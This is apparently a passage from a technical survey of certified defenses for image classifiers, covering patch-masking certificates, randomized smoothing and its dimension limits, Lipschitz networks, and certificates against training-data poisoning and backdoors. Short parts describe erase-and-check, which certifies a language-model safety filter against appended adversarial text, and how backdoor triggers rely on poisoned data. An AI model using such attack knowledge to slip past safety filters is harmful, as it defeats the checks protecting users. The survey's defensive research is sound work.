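Xiang and colleagues then reversed the approach in PatchCleanser (2022), which hides a small area of the image and shows the network the rest. Its set of masks is large enough that at least one fully covers any patch. PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone and accepts the label if all the predictions agree. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to the images whose labels differ from the majority and looks for a label that stays the same under every second mask.

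The proof requires that the network label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let M be a mask that covers it. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the network returns the right label under M, alone or with any second mask. If another first mask gives a wrong label, adding M as the second mask changes it to the right one, so a wrong label cannot stay the same under every second mask.

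Because the network receives nearly the whole picture, clean accuracy stays high. The table compares methods on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. ViP is another method based on Levine and Feizi's vote, Greedy Cutout is a better way to train the network for PatchCleanser, and PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The PatchCleanser figures appear in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), and those for ViP, PatchCURE and MRCert appear in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

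| Method | Shown to the network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band vote (2020) | a small part | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer (2021) | a small part | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP (2022) | a small part | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser (2022) | all but the masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Greedy Cutout (2023) | all but the masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | all but the masks | 81.4% | 53.4% |
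| MRCert (2026) | all but the masks | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The Greedy Cutout figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 75.5% for its own method. That number should not count as certified accuracy, because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the voting rule recovers the right label. CertMask applies one round of masks, placed so that k of them cover any patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, the rule chooses a class with exactly k votes if there is one, and the majority class otherwise. Suppose a patch fools the network on all but one of the masked images that leave it uncovered. The right class then has seven votes instead of six, and the rule returns the wrong majority class. Of the results in this comparison that have a proof, Greedy Cutout's 64.9% is the highest.

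MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE because it solves a harder problem. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can prove in advance that a clean test image is safe, but a deployed system doesn't know whether an incoming photograph already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if one of these earlier masking defenses certifies a clean image, it can never certify a patched version that fools the underlying network. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks to account for both a patch already in the picture and another that an attacker might add. In attacks on 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the network. The figure was 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none at either size.

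Masking certificates also depend heavily on training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With two ordinarily trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images, because masks alone were enough to make the networks misclassify them. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The experiment trained each network once and used digital patches, not printed ones.

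### Small changes to many pixels, and text

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives exact certificates for L1 changes as well. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the method draws a threshold for each value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. The network receives only which side of the threshold the value is on, and a threshold above 1 hides the value completely. If an attacker changes one value by δᵢ, the network's input changes only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. Summed over all values, the probability that the attack alters the input is at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, and this bounds how far any class's vote share can move. The bound holds even if the thresholds depend on one another, so the method derives all of them from a single random number. Because image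 files store only 256 levels per value, the method can try every setting of that number and compute the vote shares exactly. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample showing that the same shortcut fails for ordinary added noise. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 4, enough to turn four values from black to white, the method had 36% certified accuracy, against 27% for the best earlier one. At the highest noise level it took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

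Kumar, Feizi and colleagues adapted hiding to language models in 2023 with a procedure called erase-and-check. It erases words or word fragments from a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter catches a harmful request with nothing added, the procedure still catches it after an attacker appends text up to a set length, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

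### Tampered training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data instead of the image to be classified. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the same vote counting to this problem. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on its content, and the developer trains a separate network on each group. Adding or removing one example affects one group and so at most one vote. If the winner leads by 60 votes to 30, the attacker must change at least 15 votes to reach a tie, so the result is safe against 14 additions or removals, or 15 if the tie would go to the winner. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The guarantee also requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sorted each group's examples and fixed the random seeds. For at least half of the test images, DPA certified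 the right answer against more than 500 additions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Another version defends against attackers who change only labels. Each network trains on all the images, with only the labels outside its group hidden. This version tolerated more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, compared with fewer than 200 and 175 for the previous method.

The guarantee extends to most backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger pattern to the test image. It holds as long as the trigger would not work without the poisoned data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

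DPA's certificates are small on CIFAR-10 because each network must learn from its own group alone. More groups mean more votes but less data for each network, and a hard task needs a lot of data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), from Feizi's group, eases this tradeoff by using each example in several networks while still limiting how many votes it can affect. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the group conjectured that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defense when they use the most data-efficient learner, though that factor can still be large in practice.

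DPA assumes that a single poisoned example can flip a network's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand, then find the fewest label changes an attacker needs to overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 groups with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than 1,000 groups without it. Their main results use a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks and cover only changed labels, so they don't update DPA's figure of nine inserted images.

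Starting from a pretrained model can help much more when the task has few examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports 96% certified accuracy with three poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, a test of learning new image classes from a few pictures. That is 60% higher than DPA's score in the same test.

Other researchers have widened the threat model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train networks on random samples of the data with noise added. Their certificates can account for four limits on the attacker at once: the number of poisoned examples, how much each one's content changes, how much its label changes, and the size of any change to the test input. DPA's certificates account only for the number of poisoned examples, so a barely altered picture counts the same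 as a completely replaced one.

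## Evidence about limits: impossibility theorems and wrong answers with valid certificates

In 2018 the two Maryland groups jointly proved that when the images of a class are spread out widely enough, every classifier has adversarial examples for most of them. Nobody knows how well real photographs fit that condition. In 2020 the groups proved that as images get larger, randomized smoothing gives weaker guarantees against small changes to every pixel. Later methods have raised certified accuracy, mainly for L2 changes, but the measured gains recover only a small part of that loss. Goldstein's group also showed that a classifier can give a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

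### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each class. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube.
- The region for class c fills at most half of the cube. At most one class can break this rule.
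- The images of class c follow a probability density that never exceeds a number U_c. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, the lowest possible value, and a more concentrated class has a higher one.

Take a random image from class c. With at least the following probability, the classifier either mislabels it or has an adversarial example for it within L2 distance ε:

1 − U_c · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)),

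where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 99.4% for any classifier. A distance of 1 is small here, since opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 images are about 55 apart.

The proof starts with all the points outside the class's region, which fill at least half of the cube, and adds every point within ε of them. Isoperimetric inequalities, which relate the size of a shape to the size of its boundary, show that this enlarged set must fill nearly the whole cube. Safe images can lie only in the remaining volume, and because the density never exceeds U_c, the chance of drawing one is at most U_c times that volume. A similar effect occurs on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, where fewer than one point in seven million lies more than 0.1 away from a given hemisphere.

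A similar theorem covers L0 changes. With U_c = 1, an attacker who may alter any 150 of the 3,072 values can defeat any classifier on more than 99.8% of the class. The result is much weaker for L∞ changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels out of 255, the bound is 53% for U_c = 1 and drops to zero once U_c passes about 2.1. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because some regions of the cube nearly match it. The bound is stronger for classes that fill only a small part of the cube, and at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must be that small.

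Real images are far from evenly spread, which limits what can be concluded about them from the theorem. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a class's images stayed within half of its range. The class would fill at most 2^−3072 of the cube, so U_c would be at least 2^3072. If the classifier gave that class half of the cube, the bound would stay at zero until ε reached about 26, almost half of the cube's diagonal. Nobody can measure U_c for real photographs, so the true limit for a given dataset is unknown. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the dataset, the strength of the attacker and the norm used to measure changes. The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that may answer "I don't know", although an attacker could still push images into that category. Even where adversarial examples exist, they may be too hard to compute.

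### Why dimension alone does not decide

Shafahi and colleagues showed that higher dimension does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool in principle. Many researchers had suspected that it did, because classifiers for large photographs are easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits. The team used "big MNIST", which replaces each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable at L2 distance ε with some probability, every classifier for the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable at distance bε, and the converse also holds. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the distance stays the same relative to the image's length.

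In experiments, ordinary training produced far more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, each doubling of the image's width doubled the distance needed to fool the classifiers, as the theorem predicts, so the fragility of the ordinary classifiers came from weak training.

Classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers for 56-by-56-pixel digits, with or without adversarial training, even though the images have nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U_c. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out other differences between digits and photographs as the cause.

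Human vision is evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable for natural images. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate, so a robust classifier may exist even if current training does not find it. Researchers still use the geometric argument for narrower questions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, applies it to convolutional networks with random weights.

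### The limit on smoothing

Kumar and colleagues asked how large a radius smoothing can certify from the vote shares p₁ and p₂ of the top two classes. Their theorem covers any noise that is independent for each pixel value and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². If p₁ is at least one half, the largest Lp radius that holds for every classifier with those vote shares is at most

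σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂),

where d is the number of pixel values. For p = 2 the power of d is zero, so dimension has no effect. For p above 2 the bound shrinks as d grows, and for L∞ it shrinks as 1/√d.

The proof constructs a classifier that is as fragile as possible. This classifier looks only at the sum of all the pixel values, measured from the original image x:

1. The noise adds d independent terms to the sum. Their total behaves roughly like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ√d.
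2. The classifier returns class one if the sum is below a threshold s₁ and class two if it is above a higher threshold s₂. The thresholds are chosen to produce the vote shares p₁ and p₂, and both are at most a constant times σ√d.
3. The attacker raises every pixel value by a small amount t, which moves the sum by d · t. The vote flips once d · t passes (s₁ + s₂)/2, so a t of about σ/√d, times a constant, is enough.
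4. This change has L∞ size t and Lp size t · d^(1/p). Putting in the limits on s₁ and s₂ gives the bound.

A certificate that uses only p₁ and p₂ must assign the same radius to this classifier and to a more robust one with the same votes, so it can never certify a larger radius.

Ordinary Gaussian smoothing already gives an L∞ certificate, because an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the L2 radius is 1.16. The table converts it to brightness levels out of 255 and gives the theorem's upper limit for the same values.

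| Dataset | Pixel values (d) | L∞ radius from Gaussian noise | Upper limit for any noise the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.35 levels | 16.3 levels |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.76 levels | 2.3 levels |

Even a 99% vote therefore certifies less than one brightness level on ImageNet, where adversarial training experiments use budgets of 2 or 4 levels. Some kinds of noise certify much smaller radii than Gaussian noise. For noise spread evenly between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues proved that the L∞ radius is below 2b/d even if the vote is unanimous. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, that limit is about 0.14 levels on CIFAR-10.

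The theorem still allows for a noise shape that interferes less with the network's classification, which would raise p₁ and could make up for the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, training a new network for each noise shape and each σ. For the median image, p₁ depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

The result does not apply to every certificate. A certificate could be larger if it used more than the top two vote shares or noise that varies with the image. Ablation and patch certificates address other threat models.

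### Replies to the theorem

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that larger images can tolerate more noise because averaging neighboring pixels cancels much of it. A developer could then raise σ in proportion to √d and keep the same vote shares, which would keep the L∞ radius constant. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they compared CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. At σ = 0.12, the network classified the larger noisy images so much better that the certified radius grew with resolution, even for p above 2.

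Testing on shrunken copies of one dataset is artificial, though, because people usually use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. At σ = 0.25, the median L2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the L∞ radius fell by nearly the full factor of √(150,528/3,072) = 7. But ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, which makes the votes closer regardless of dimension.

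In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Levine, Kumar, Goldstein and Feizi tried to enlarge the certificate by using the gradient of the vote share as well as the vote share itself. The gradient measures how fast the share changes as the image changes. They found the best certificate that these two quantities allow for Gaussian noise, and it was only modestly larger. They called this "a meaningful negative result" because the bound cannot be improved using these two quantities alone.

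Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. For a simple classifier whose boundary is a sharp cone, the usual certificate for uniform noise can fall to zero as dimension grows, even though the smoothed classifier is perfectly safe. On CIFAR-10, widening the noise slightly raised the vote for the right class on nearly half of the correctly classified images, which proves that the usual certificate is too small for those images. Testing the network with several kinds of noise can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true radius without lowering accuracy, but in the general proof, the number of noise distributions it uses grows exponentially with dimension.

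Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use one additional noise distribution. Under assumptions they describe as mild, they prove that the certified L2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, so the L∞ radius, obtained by dividing by √d, would no longer shrink as d grows. This is the strongest theoretical answer to the 2020 result. The two results are consistent because the certificate uses a vote share that the 2020 theorem leaves out. The proof doesn't show whether large networks meet the assumptions, and Li and colleagues write only that their method "may be able to break the curse". A year later, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) listed this method as a possible solution but found that little other work had tried to solve the problem.

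*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two smaller, interleaved images. One takes the pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block, and the other takes the rest. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each half, and the method adds each class's vote shares from the two halves. If the winning class has a share of p in both halves, the certified L2 radius is √2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is √2 times the usual radius for two classes.

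On ImageNet, with the best training method they tested, this raised certified accuracy from 54.0% to 58.4% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and from 42.2% to 44.1% at a radius of 1.0. It does not remove the effect of dimension, because their upper bound for two equal halves is twice as high but still falls as 1/√d. They also present the effect of dimension as a problem for L2 certificates, but their plot lowers σ as the images grow. With σ and the vote shares fixed, the Gaussian L2 radius does not depend on d.

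Kumar and colleagues ended their paper by recommending noise that depends on the input. However, an attacker who changes the image might also change the noise level, and the usual proof assumes a fixed level. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that one natural extension of the proof allows the noise level to vary only slightly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a different method from the one by Xia and colleagues, avoids this problem by smoothing twice. One smoothed network picks the noise level and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. A second classifies the image at that level and certifies a radius for its answer. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system.

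At L2 radii from 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the method certified 16% to 20% more images than earlier input-dependent methods, using about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the advantage was 17.1% at an L2 radius of 1.0. Multiplying the L2 radius by some factor multiplies the L∞ radius by the same factor, so the √2 gain from splitting images makes up little of the sevenfold loss between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

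Changing the voting procedure can also make the certificate false. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, before counting the votes. Suppose a system discards nine copies out of ten and one class wins 90% of the rest. That class has only 9% of all copies, but putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a large radius. In a published system of this kind, Khilji and colleagues found changes inside the stated radius that altered the answer. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate.

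### Certificates without noise

A network can also be robust by design if there is a limit on how fast its output can change with its input. In the two-class case, the network outputs one number, f(x), whose sign gives the class. If moving the image by an L2 distance r changes that number by at most K · r, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, the predicted class is certified not to change within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but this value is usually far too high. It is much tighter if each layer preserves distances, as multiplication by an orthogonal matrix does. Singla and Feizi built convolutional layers with this property in 2021.

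*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to networks with two billion parameters. Earlier methods stored an ordinary matrix and converted it to an orthogonal one during training, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly, using an approximation that needs little computation and is accurate for small steps. It also drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all distances can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some of its channels by one place.

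The table gives results for L2 changes, where a radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. The CIFAR-10 figures are for training without generated images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Singla and Feizi's layers | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LiResNet (earlier Lipschitz network) | 18.8% | 14.2% |
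| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Better layers account for only part of the progress since 2021. In a larger network trained with generated images, Singla and Feizi's layers certified 78.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.7% for a LipNeXt network about six times the size.

Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with 42.2% for the ordinary version and 44.1% for the split-image version that Xia and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because they consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering that chance would take still more runs of the network per image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error and needs only one run.

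Smoothing may come to require less computation. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) use a single run to estimate the effect of the noise, treating most of the network as linear near the image. This cut the computation needed for a certificate by almost a factor of ten, and by up to a factor of 494 on small devices. But their confidence bound applies to the estimated votes, so the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation.

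Lipschitz networks use no noise, so the theorem by Kumar and colleagues does not apply to them. The networks' L2 certificates still convert poorly to L∞. On an ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.66 brightness levels per pixel.

### Wrong answers with valid certificates

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this difference in *Breaking certified defenses*. They altered images by more than the certified radius but kept them natural-looking, and the classifier gave a wrong label and issued a certificate for it. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labeled a black swan as a hook.

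These certificates were true, unlike the ones that Khilji and colleagues found, because no small change to an altered image would change its label. The original photograph's certificate was also true, but the altered image lay outside its radius. Certified accuracy is unaffected because researchers compute it on unaltered images whose correct labels they know. But someone who receives an image from an unknown source could be misled if they take a large certified radius as a sign that the label is right.

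Against smoothed classifiers, the less restricted of the attack's two versions succeeded on every test image for which the classifier gave an answer. The certificates for these wrong answers looked more convincing on some datasets than on others. The table gives mean certified L2 radii.

| Dataset | σ | Untouched images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
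| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but their ImageNet results at the two higher noise levels show the opposite. To save computation, they tried only ten of the possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Based on these figures, rejecting images with small radii would catch some of the ImageNet attacks, but on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 it would tend to reject unattacked images first.
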